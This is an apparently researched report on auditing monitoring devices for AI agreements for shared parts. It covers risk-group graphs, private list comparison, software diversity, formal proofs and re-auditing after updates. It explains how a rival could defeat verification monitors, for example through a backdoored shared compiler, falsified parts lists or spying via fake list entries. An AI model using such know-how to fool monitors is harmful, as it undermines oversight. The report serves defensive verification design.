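| How each component got in: linked, copied or loaded at run time | The xz backdoor | Watch what each program loads, and match functions in compiled code |
| Code ancestry: the original project, the date of any fork and the old code that remains | OpenSSL and LibreSSL | Compare source code function by function |
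| Maintainers, and anyone else who can publish a release | Jia Tan | Read the project's public history and release signatures |
| The repository version and release archive behind each component | The xz backdoor | Build from both and compare the results |
| Compilers, scanners and other build tools, with their versions and where they came from | Thompson's compiler, LiteLLM | Rebuild the software with the declared tools and with different ones |
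| Standards, reference code, research papers and tables of constants that programmers followed | SPDM, Frozen Heart | Interview the programmers and look for known mistakes |
| Chip models and revisions, factories and packaging sites | Replaced dies | Image a random sample |
| Licensed or open cores, with their versions and whether the chip maker received code or a layout | VeeR in Caliptra | Inspect the design code and licences |
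| Chip design tools, and the tools used to check their output | Thompson's argument applied to chips | Repeat the checks with another company's tool |
| Firmware and cryptographic libraries on each chip, including read-only code | ROCA, EUCLEAK | Read the code where possible, and test keys and signatures for known patterns |
| Signing keys: the public half, and who holds the private half | PKfail | Read the public keys from the device |

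## Finding the shared parts that defeat every check

An auditor with an inventory of each device's parts can look for those whose failure would let a violation past every device. Searching for duplicates is not enough, because the failure of a part shared by two of three devices may do no harm by itself, while the failures of two parts from different devices may together disable all three.

Cloud computing companies have a similar problem. They keep copies of data on several servers, but the copies don't help if all the servers depend on one switch. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method, INDaaS, for finding such weaknesses before anything fails. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (2015), describes it in full. The thesis includes the example of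 a storm in Dublin that knocked out a power source and its backup generator, making both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region unavailable for hours. A customer who had rented from both companies for safety could have lost access to both.

### From an inventory to a graph

In an INDaaS audit, the client first specifies which systems to audit, how much redundancy they should have and which types of component to consider. Programs on each machine then collect its dependencies. The prototype used three existing tools for this. One inferred network connections from traffic, one listed the hardware, and one traced the dependencies of installed Linux packages. INDaaS converts all the results to a common format. An AI verifier would need the fuller inventory described in the previous section.

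INDaaS next builds a graph of how failures spread. Failures of single parts are at the bottom, and the event the client wants to prevent is at the top. Logic gates connect them. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. For example, a server's disk and processor feed an OR gate, because losing either one stops the server. Two interchangeable network routes feed an AND gate, because the server stays connected until both are down.

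In a graph for AI verification, the top event would be an undetected violation. A device would count as failed if it missed the violation, even if it seemed to work normally. The devices would feed into an AND gate if one correct alarm were enough to expose the violation. The three clusters in Cankaya's overview work roughly this way, since the parties investigate whenever the verdicts differ.

An auditor may not know how much redundancy a device has inside. Zhai shows that replacing an inner AND gate with an OR gate can overstate the chance of total failure but never understate it. The auditor can therefore start by treating every part as essential, then study the parts that seem to matter most.

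### Minimal risk groups

A risk group is a set of components whose joint failure causes the top event, and it is minimal if every member's failure is needed. In an example from Zhai, one system depends on parts A1 and A2, and its backup depends on A2 and A3. Both systems fail if A2 fails or if A1 and A3 both fail, so the minimal risk groups are {A2} and {A1, A3}. {A1, A2} is also a risk group, but it is not minimal because A2's failure is sufficient.

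INDaaS can rank the groups by size or, if the client can estimate how often parts fail, by probability. Suppose that A1, A2 and A3 fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The chance that both systems fail is

0.2 + (0.1 × 0.3) − (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.224

The subtraction corrects for cases where all three parts fail, which the first two terms count twice. INDaaS then divides each group's probability by the total to get its relative importance. This is 0.89 for A2 and 0.13 for the pair, so the client should deal with A2 first.

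An auditor can count the parts a rival state would have to compromise but can only guess the probability of a secret flaw, so the count is often the better guide against such a rival. Even so, two poorly protected parts could be easier to compromise than one well-protected part.

### An example with three monitoring devices

Suppose that three parties each supply a monitoring device, and that cheating succeeds only if all three fail. Each device has four parts and fails if any one of them does:

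| | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | K1 | K2 | K3 |
| Cryptographic library | L | L | L2 |
| Root of trust | H | H2 | H |
| Build tools | T1 | T2 | T1 |

No part is in all three devices, so no single failure in this table can defeat them all. But there are ten minimal risk groups of two parts:

- L disables A and B, so it needs only one part of C: K3, L2, H or T1. That makes four pairs.
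- H disables A and C, so it needs one part of B. The pair with L is already on the list, which leaves K2, H2 and T2.
- T1 also disables A and C, and forms three more pairs with the same parts of B.

There are also six groups of three. Each contains K1, one of K2, H2 and T2, and one of K3 and L2.

If each part fails independently with probability 0.01, each pair fails with probability 0.0001, and the ten pairs together contribute about 0.001. The groups of three add almost nothing. Correcting for overlaps between the groups gives an exact figure of 0.00098. Three four-part devices with no shared parts would all fail with probability (1 − 0.99⁴)³, or about 0.00006. Sharing therefore makes total failure 16 times as likely, even though no part is common to all three devices.

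Now suppose that a deeper inventory also covers the components of the build tools. T1 and T2 come from different companies, but both contain the same compiler, F. A compromised F could put a backdoor into all three devices, so F is a risk group by itself. If F also fails with probability 0.01, the estimated chance of total failure for the same devices rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00098, or about 0.011, which is 11 times the previous figure.

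The result also depends on the rule for raising an alarm. If the parties used a majority vote, cheating would succeed once two devices failed. L, H or T1 alone could then defeat the system, and the chance of failure would be about 0.03 even without F. The parties need to settle this rule before they can tell which shared parts are dangerous.

### Exact and sampled searches

Sixteen groups are easy to list by hand, but a real inventory may have thousands of parts. INDaaS finds the groups with an exact algorithm that works upwards through the graph. Each part starts as a group of its own. At an OR gate, the algorithm collects the groups from all the inputs. At an AND gate, it forms every combination of one group from each input. For the three devices above (without F), that produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The algorithm then removes duplicates and any group with an unnecessary member,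 which leaves the 16.

Because of this multiplication, the exact algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Zhai proves that even finding one smallest risk group is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

The alternative is random sampling. In each round, the program randomly decides whether each part fails, then checks whether the top event happens. If it does, the program records the failed parts as a risk group. Each round is quick, but the program may miss some groups, and the groups it records may include parts that didn't need to fail for the top event to happen.

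Zhai calculates how many rounds this takes for a system of five parts that fails when any three of them fail. Such a system has ten minimal groups, and the program needs 94 rounds on average to find all ten exactly. But each added part doubles the number of combinations, so the calculation gives little reason to expect sampling to work on a system with thousands of parts, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

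In a simulated data centre with 4,176 servers, switches and routers, a million rounds of sampling found 92 per cent of the minimal risk groups in 90 minutes. The exact algorithm took 1,046 minutes. Most cloud companies would probably accept missing 8 per cent of the groups to save that time. A verifier should be less willing, because a rival needs only one of the missing groups and can run the exact search to find it.

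A verifier can find all the smallest groups without the full exact search by making each component, then each pair, fail and checking whether the top event occurs. At the speed of the sampling experiment, testing all 4,176 components would take about 23 seconds, and testing all 8.7 million pairs would take about 13 hours. The verifier could then use sampling to look for larger groups.

#### Redundancy that nobody had checked

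Zhai also tried INDaaS on the layout of a real data centre, where a client wanted to keep copies of a service in two racks. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs of racks had no unexpected risk group, meaning a risk group smaller than the client intended. A client picking two racks at random would have had a 14 per cent chance of getting the redundancy they wanted.

Another test used a small laboratory cloud with four servers. A database ran on two virtual machines, so that one could take over if the other failed. INDaaS reported that the failure of a single server could stop both, because the cloud's management software had automatically placed them on that server. Verification clusters that use virtual machines could have the same problem, even if the parties chose different software for each one.

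Both tests dealt with accidental faults, and neither shows how often monitoring devices would share a part. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) also points out that an audit before deployment cannot detect risks that later updates introduce.

### What Jaccard similarity can hide

A simpler approach is to measure how much two parts lists overlap. Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared components by all the distinct ones, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Zhai used it to compare the software packages behind four databases, as if four cloud companies each offered one of them:

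| Pair of databases | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| MongoDB and CouchDB | 0.14 |
| MongoDB and Redis | 0.15 |
| Riak and CouchDB | 0.21 |
| Riak and Redis | 0.29 |
| Redis and CouchDB | 0.35 |
| Riak and MongoDB | 0.51 |

A customer who wanted two independent databases would do better with MongoDB and CouchDB than with Riak and MongoDB. The Ethereum programs Besu and Teku, with a score of 0.41, would come second from the bottom of this list. But even the best pair shared about one in seven of its distinct packages, and the score does not show whether a flaw in any shared package could stop both databases.

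Jaccard similarity treats all components as equally important. If two monitoring devices have 500 components each and share only one, their similarity is 1/999, or about 0.001. But if the shared component signs every reading, a flaw in it could let an attacker forge the evidence from both devices. Another two devices that share 400 of their 500 components would score 0.67, yet they might be safer if the shared components were all translations and help files.

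Scores for three devices can be even more misleading, because they count only components that all three share. Before compiler F was discovered, the three devices in the example scored zero, even though ten pairs of parts could defeat them. With F included, they share one component out of ten, a score of 0.10. The best combination of three databases in the study scored 0.11. Zhai mentions a convention that lists scoring 0.75 or more are significantly correlated. A verifier who approved anything below 0.75 would therefore approve three devices that a single compiler could defeat.

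Jaccard similarity is useful for choosing which products to examine first. To judge whether they are independent, the auditor needs the risk groups.

### Comparing lists without disclosing them

So far the auditor has been able to see all the lists, but rivals may refuse to hand them over because a parts list can reveal trade secrets and help attackers. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which even a minimally detailed SBOM made it easier to develop working attacks, with a 77 per cent success rate in a controlled setting.

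INDaaS therefore includes a private comparison, using a technique called private set intersection cardinality. The parties learn how many entries their lists have in common, but not which ones. With three parties, it works like this:

1. Each party writes its components under agreed names and calculates a hash of each name.
2. It encrypts the hashes with its own secret key, shuffles them and passes them to the next party.
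3. That party encrypts them again with its own key, shuffles them and passes them on. This continues until all three parties have encrypted every list.
4. The parties share the encrypted lists and count the entries that match.

Hashing alone would not be enough because most software package names are public, so a rival could hash them all and look for matches. Encryption prevents this because the rival doesn't have the other parties' keys. Shuffling stops a party from recognising its own entries by their position when the list comes back.

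Matching entries remain recognisable because the encryption is commutative, which means that the order of the keys makes no difference. One such method raises each number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 23, a component's hash is 5, and two parties' keys are 3 and 7. Encrypting with 3 first gives 10 (the remainder of 5³), and encrypting that with 7 gives 14. Encrypting with 7 first gives 17, and encrypting that with 3 also gives 14. Both parties' entries for this component therefore end up as 14. Real systems use far larger numbers, and the INDaaS prototype used 1,024-bit keys.

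#### The cost at 100,000 components

In Zhai's tests with three parties and 100,000 components on each list, each party needed about 200 seconds of computing on ordinary workstations from a decade ago, so computing power should not be an obstacle for states.

For very long lists, INDaaS can save time by estimating the Jaccard similarity from a sample, but this is unsuitable for finding a single shared part. If two lists of 100,000 components had one in common, an estimate based on 10,000 samples would show no overlap about 95 per cent of the time, so a verifier should do the full count.

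#### What the counts reveal

The private comparison drops the graph and treats each device as a flat list of parts, but the counts can still be informative. In the three-device example, before the discovery of F, the parties could compare each pair of lists and all three together. They would learn that A and B share one part, A and C share two, and B and C share none. Since each list has four entries, they could then work out that there are ten minimal groups of two parts and six of three, without anyone naming a part.

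The parties would still miss F unless their lists included the compilers inside their build tools.

### False lists

INDaaS assumes that participants are "honest but curious", meaning that they may try to learn more than they should but will follow the protocol and enter their true lists. Zhai considers this realistic for cloud companies, but acknowledges that some might leave out components to look more independent. The assumption is a poor one for a state that plans to cheat.

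A party can hide a dangerous overlap by leaving just one entry off its list. It could also add fake entries to lower its Jaccard similarity. Two lists of 500 that share 100 entries score 0.11, but if one party adds 9,100 fake entries, the score drops to 0.01. The number of matches stays at 100, so the parties should rely on that count rather than the score.

A party can also use false lists to spy on a rival. If it enters one real component and fills the rest of the list with nonsense, it will learn whether the rival has that component. By repeating this with other components, it could reconstruct the rival's list. The parties could prevent this by limiting the number of comparisons and requiring each party to commit to one list beforehand.

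#### Signed records and spot checks

One of the two safeguards Zhai suggests is to use trusted hardware, such as a TPM, to confirm that each party is running the comparison correctly. Between rivals this would be partly circular, because the TPMs may be among the shared parts. Some TPMs have also had flaws that could let their owners forge attestations. A TPM also could not detect that a party had left a component off its list before entering it.

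The more promising safeguard is for each party to sign and keep the list it used. An authorised inspector could later demand the list and compare it with the device, much as tax authorities audit some taxpayers. The signature would make it hard for a dishonest party to claim that it had used a different list.

Random spot checks work well when a party leaves many components off its list, but they will probably miss a single omission. If a device has 5,000 components and one is missing from the list, an inspector who examines 500 at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The inspector would do better to examine every component that can read, change or sign the evidence, along with the tools used to build those components, and check the rest at random. Even then, the inspector could miss parts that the inventory methods fail to detect.

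### Names that do not match

Even honest lists can make devices look more independent than they are. INDaaS identifies a software package by its standard name and version number, so two consecutive versions of OpenSSL would count as different components even if both had the same flaw. LibreSSL would not match OpenSSL, however much old code they still shared. The comparison will also miss a shared library if one vendor lists it by name and another lists only the product that contains it.

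The parties could reduce the problem by repeating the comparison with different kinds of entry. One round might use package names without version numbers, another the original project behind each fork, and another the standards and reference code that programmers followed. If they have the source code, they could also enter a hash of each function, calculated as in the search for copied source code.

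A list of functions could be much longer than a list of packages, but newer protocols can handle lists that long. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing*, counted the entries common to ten lists of about a million each in 9.2 seconds, not including calculations the parties can do in advance. Their method also supports more specific queries, such as which components are in devices A and C but not in B. Like INDaaS, it assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

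Before relying on a count of shared components, the parties could test their naming rules on two products already known to share some. If the comparison misses those, a count of zero for the real devices is weak evidence that they share none.

### A count does not identify the part

Suppose the comparison finds one match between two devices. The parties know that the devices share something, but it might be a harmless font or the code that signs every reading. They can't judge the risk or replace the part until they know what it is.

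They could narrow it down by dividing their lists in two according to the hashes, counting the matches in one half, and repeating this in the half that contains the match. About 17 rounds would isolate one component among 100,000. Each round is half the size of the one before, so the search would take less than seven minutes at the speed of the INDaaS prototype. Each party would then know that the other has this component, so they should agree to the search in advance.

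#### Protocols that name the shared parts

Other protocols reveal shared components directly. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for one party to learn which entries on its own list also appear on a minimum number of lists, and who has them. With three devices and a minimum of two, the party with device A would find L, H and T1. Each party would need a turn searching, because the searcher learns nothing about components that only the others share.

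With five parties and a minimum of three lists, the faster of two versions took 6.2 seconds for lists of 65,536 entries and 24.8 seconds for 262,144. With that minimum, this version does not protect the lists if two parties pool what they learn. The slower version took 208 seconds for the shorter lists but remains secure even if all but one of the parties collude, which would matter if allied states took part in the comparison. Both versions assume that all parties follow the protocol.

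*Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) drops that assumption. It includes a version that is secure against parties who break the protocol. That version took 2.0 to 4.5 seconds for lists of 262,144 entries, depending on the number of parties. But this security doesn't prevent a party from entering a false list. The protocol also finds only components that are on every list, so it would have found nothing in the three-device example before F was discovered.

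### Answering questions about a hidden SBOM

A party could instead keep its SBOM secret and prove particular facts about it. In the zkSBOM system from Sorger and colleagues, a supplier signs a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the list without revealing them, and records it in a public log with a hash of the product. A customer can then ask whether the product contains a component with a known flaw and receive a proof of the answer. The supplier cannot change the list after the flaw becomes public, or use different lists for different customers, without being detected.

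In one test, the system proved that the Apache Druid database contained a version of Log4j vulnerable to Log4Shell. Creating a commitment for 1,000 components took about 0.27 seconds, and proofs about a single component took less than 0.01 seconds.

The proofs reveal more than whether one package is present, because public records show which packages depend on each other. A customer who learns that a product contains one package can infer that it contains many others. Sorger and colleagues estimate that a proof of presence reveals an average of 17 further components for JavaScript packages and 120 for Rust. A proof of absence rules out only about one further component.

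Verifiers could use this system to check for a part they already suspect, such as compiler F, if the committed list includes build tools. However, a state that asks about an obscure library might reveal that it knows of a flaw there. It could hide its interest by also asking about other components, but each answer would disclose more of the rival's list.

The system has the same two weaknesses as the private count. It relies on the supplier's original list being honest, and mismatched names can produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. Sorger and colleagues know of no study of private set intersection for sharing SBOMs, although INDaaS had used the technique on lists of software packages more than a decade earlier.

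#### Proving that every hidden part follows a rule

*VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) offers a way for a supplier to show, with a single proof, that all its hidden dependencies come from an official package collection and satisfy a rule, for example that none has a known vulnerability. The proof is about 13 kilobytes long, however many dependencies there are.

Two rivals could use it to show that neither device contains any component from an agreed list of risky ones. But they would have to trust both the package collection and the auditor who decides which packages satisfy the rule. Verification devices will also contain custom code and chip designs that aren't in any public collection.

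#### Showing different readers different parts

Another option is to give a neutral inspector more information than the rival gets. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) describes Petra, a system that encrypts selected parts of an SBOM so that only authorised readers can see them. The inspector might see every component while the rival sees only the operating system and the encryption library. Readers can check that nobody has altered the document and that an encrypted entry matches its readable version.

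This would suit the signed records that Zhai proposes, because the inspector and the rival could confirm that they hold the same list. But Abu Ishgair and colleagues warn that checking whether an SBOM is complete and accurate is considerably harder than checking whether someone has altered it. The inspector still has to examine the device to find out whether the list is complete and accurate.

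## Removing, rewriting or keeping a shared part

Once an audit has identified a shared part, the parties can remove the function it performs, substitute another product, commission an independent rewrite, or keep the part and examine it more closely. The best choice depends on what else would have to fail along with the part for a violation to go undetected.

### What each option achieves

Removing a shared part works best when no device needs its function. Four of the OpenSSL flaws announced in January 2026 could not affect BoringSSL because its developers had deleted the affected code years before. Removing a function also means losing whatever it was useful for. Attackers have one less way into a monitoring device that cannot receive remote updates, but somebody has to visit the data centre to install every fix.

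A substitute lowers the risk only if it comes from a different codebase. LibreSSL is a fork of OpenSSL, so replacing OpenSSL with it in one device might achieve little. A substitute also brings its own bugs, and the parties then have to follow two projects' security notices and test two sets of updates.

A rewrite gives the parties more control over where the code comes from, but it usually takes the longest, and new code hasn't had years of use to expose its mistakes. Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own, which protected new tokens from the EUCLEAK flaw but not those it had already sold.

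Keeping the shared part avoids the delay and new bugs that could come from removing or rewriting it, but a flaw in the part could still cause the systems that use it to fail together. Examining the part helps only if the examination would probably find such a flaw.

The three monitoring devices from the previous section show how these options compare. All three depended on compiler F, every part failed with probability 0.01, and one correct alarm was enough to expose a violation.

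| Change | Probability that all three devices miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.011 |
| Examine F until its failure probability is 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| Replace F in device C with an unrelated, equally reliable compiler | 0.0016 |
| Replace F in device C with an unrelated compiler that fails ten times as often | 0.0033 |
| Examine F, and also replace it in device C with an equally reliable compiler | 0.0011 |

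Even a much worse compiler is worth installing in device C, although C alone would then miss about 14 per cent of violations. Under a majority vote, however, it would raise the chance of failure from 0.040 to 0.044, because F could still disable devices A and B together. The parties would need a different compiler in each device to stop any one compiler from deciding a majority vote.

### The monoculture debate

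The case for variety is older than AI verification. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Bace and colleagues warned about the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows, a few weeks after the Blaster worm spread through a single Windows flaw. They called this dependence a monoculture, a word from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. Three monitoring devices would need three different operating systems under that rule, but they could all use the same encryption library.

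One reply is that a single well-maintained component can be safer than several neglected ones, since reviewers and money are limited. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) instead favours a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which software varies each copy of a program, for example by arranging its memory differently. An attack that relies on one arrangement then fails on most copies. This helps against memory errors such as those in the TPM reference code, but not against logic errors, which every copy still contains.

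A comparison shows when the first reply holds. Suppose two devices either share a library that fails with probability *s*, or use separate libraries that each fail with probability *r*. If the separate libraries fail independently, both fail with probability *r*², so they are safer when *r*² is less than *s*. With *s* at 0.001, separate libraries would be safer even if each were 30 times as likely to fail as the shared one.

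Against a capable state, sharing one well-maintained library can be safer than using two neglected ones. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a one in ten chance that a rival knows of a secret flaw in the well-maintained library, and a one in two chance for each neglected one. The rival would then have a one in four chance of being able to defeat both neglected libraries, compared with one in ten for the shared library. Using different libraries helps only if each is fairly hard to break.

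#### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a partial test of whether a shared component gets better maintenance. Before Heartbleed, the project had one full-time developer. It received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned most of its income from contract work. Competing companies worth billions had built products on OpenSSL, and each could leave the upkeep to the others.

Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for widely used open-source projects. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Intel each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid two developers to work on OpenSSL full time and supported an outside audit. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) found substantial improvements in OpenSSL's activity, code quality and working practices. It also warned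 against judging a project by its number of known flaws, because a low number may only mean that nobody is looking for them.

This supports the reply up to a point. Every product that used OpenSSL could benefit from the new money at once, which would not have happened if the same products had relied on a dozen obscure libraries. But some of the flaws that AISLE's system found in OpenSSL dated from 1998, so they had survived more than a decade of better funding. The money also came only after a disaster. Thousands of packages relied on XZ Utils, but that did not bring it a second trustworthy maintainer. If the parties to an AI agreement keep a shared part, they should therefore pay for its upkeep from the start.

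### Why separate rewrites can fail together

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, provides the standard evidence that separately written programs can fail together.

The experimenters gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to read radar data, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but were not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The experimenters then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

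Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with an expected 127 if the failures had been independent, according to the software engineering blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. The failures did not depend on the university either, since all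 the common faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that separately written versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Their result still weakens the case for variety. If joint failures are ten times as common as they would be if the libraries failed independently, two separate libraries are better than a shared one with *s* = 0.001 only if each fails less than one time in a hundred. With independent failures, the limit is about one in thirty.

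#### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI has made rewrites much cheaper, so rival states might have coding agents write theirs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

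The most common error, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the AI company or programming language often made no difference. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs written by different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. The models had probably learned from much of the same text, so their training data is another possible shared dependency. Two states that each ask an AI model to rewrite a library should record which model they used, as they would record the compiler.

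Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues let the majority decide in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single program. Voting removed the worst individual errors but could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

Separate specifications might reduce these shared mistakes. In earlier work described by Knight and Leveson, Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language, then checked mathematically that they agreed before any programming began. The parties to an AI agreement could do the same for a network tap.

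#### A wrong address on Holesky

Separate programs can also fail because of their settings, as Ethereum's developers learned after 24 February 2025, when they activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a network for testing changes before they reach the real one. Participants join an Ethereum network by sending a deposit to a particular address, and the upgrade required the programs that process transactions to track those deposits.

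The correct address differs from one Ethereum network to another. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that the teams behind three of the five programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had not set the right one for Holesky. EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* explains that some programs did not account for these differences between networks. After a deposit, the three programs accepted an invalid block of transactions. Erigon and Reth handled it correctly, so the network split in two.

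Developers found the cause within an hour and soon released fixes. But a large majority of the network was running the three faulty programs and had already endorsed the invalid block. Seri-Levi writes in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that the correct programs then had trouble finding the valid chain, because they normally follow the chain with the most support. Three days after the upgrade, the valid chain had only about 10 per cent of the stake, the deposits that give participants their votes.

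Nothing suggests that the three teams copied the error from one another, and checking their code for shared libraries would probably not have revealed it. Comparing their settings would have, since two of the five programs had a different address. The split also shows why a verifier should investigate every disagreement instead of taking a majority vote, which two correct devices out of five would lose.

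One developer proposed that all the teams adopt a single configuration format, which would make it harder for a team to leave out an address. But if the teams also took the addresses from one common file, an error in that file could affect all five programs at once. Each team should therefore still check the values against an independent record.

### Very simple hardware

Some parts will have to stay shared, perhaps because both sides insist on the same device or there is no good alternative. One way to make such a part safer is to make it simple enough to inspect completely.

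Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. A computer can measure the object's radiation, compare it with that of a known warhead and show only whether the two match. The owner worries that the computer will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that it contains a hidden switch that makes it always report a match.

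Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that Apple used in its early computers. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and simulated the entire circuit. Nobody making such chips in the 1970s or 1980s could have known that inspectors might one day use them, so there was little reason to plant a backdoor. The 6502 has bugs, but programmers have had decades to find and document them.

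Using old chips protects the parties only if the chips really are old, because a rival could alter a new copy or sell a counterfeit as an original. The parties could buy more chips than they need from unrelated sellers and open a random sample. Any modern electronics connected to the processor, such as those in a radiation detector, would need separate checks.

The larger obstacle for AI verification is speed. A 6502 typically runs at about one million clock ticks per second. A network link carrying 100 gigabits per second would deliver 12,500 bytes in each tick, so the processor could not hash the traffic. It could record readings from a power meter, or compare the verdicts of three analysis clusters and raise an alarm if they differed. A very simple device is useful in these roles, because a fault in the component that compares the verdicts could defeat all three clusters.

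### Machine-checked proofs

Complex software that has to stay shared needs a different approach, called formal verification. Somebody states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads outside its memory", and proves it mathematically. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, rather than only the inputs somebody tested.

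Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

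The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these tests would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proof checker Rocq verified the result. The project also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including a memory flaw in the widely used library libexpat, as OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

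Proof checking suits rivals because neither has to trust the AI that wrote a proof. Each side can run the checker on its own computers, and a false proof should fail however persuasive it looks. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and has invited others to verify them.

#### What the proofs leave out

A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. A proof that the relevant code cannot crash could have ruled out the 2023 memory errors in the TPM reference code. It would not have revealed the later flaw that let a TPM certify a key held outside it, or the weak keys from Infineon's library, because in both cases the program ran normally. Similarly, a proof that code follows a standard would not reveal a gap in the standard itself, like the one in SPDM.

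The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. They assume a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor with a simplified model of Linux. A device with an Intel processor runs different machine code, so these proofs would not apply to it directly. But a week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering a complete program for the x86 processors that Intel and AMD make.

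Other recent proofs establish more than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that its users can authenticate each other. Similar proofs for SPDM or Caliptra's firmware would be more useful to a verifier because they could directly address forged attestations.

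A computer can check the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines state what the proofs should show and describe how the processor behaves. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) warns that a mistake in definitions like these, or in the checker, can invalidate the result, and that verified systems have had bugs even after careful review. He wants developers to say which properties they have proved instead of calling a program "formally verified".

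Proofs can therefore create new shared dependencies. If both rivals use the same checker and the same model of the processor, an error in either could mislead them both. They could reduce this risk by writing separate models and using two checkers, such as Rocq and Lean, which was used for the Signal proofs. Neither checker would detect a physical attack like EUCLEAK unless the models described the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

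A proof about compiled code applies only to that exact version of the code. Claude patched some libraries before proving them safe, so the proof doesn't cover devices with unpatched copies. When a vendor releases an update, someone has to prove the new version safe too.

### Auditing again after each update

Updates can also undo the other remedies. A vendor might replace a rewritten library with the original to fix a bug quickly, or a new feature might bring in a component that a rival's device already contains. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) describes CloudCanary, a system that repeats an audit whenever a cloud service changes. It takes a snapshot of the network and software, then looks for bugs that could cause several failures together and for small groups of network components that would cause them by failing at the same time.

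CloudCanary adapts existing tools that search for the lowest-weight way to satisfy a logical formula. For an audit, the formula describes how the whole service could fail, so a low-weight solution is a likely or easy route to failure. The system found the 20 most critical weaknesses in a network of 70,656 nodes in three minutes, about 500 times faster than earlier tools. It can also recommend repairs.

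At that speed, the parties could analyse every update before installing it. Making a new inventory would take much longer, so they could first compare the old and new files and examine only the changes. A list of the 20 worst weaknesses is not enough against a rival, so the parties should also repeat the full search for single parts and pairs. They should repeat this search whenever someone discloses a flaw, even if no device has changed.

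Urgent fixes make this harder. After Heartbleed, attackers began scanning for the flaw within a day, and a thorough audit of the new version could easily take longer. If one correct alarm is enough, the parties could install the fix on one device immediately and leave the others on the old version until the audit is complete. A violator would then need both the old flaw and a new one in the update to defeat every device during the audit. This would not work under a majority vote, because the devices with the old flaw could outvote the repaired one.
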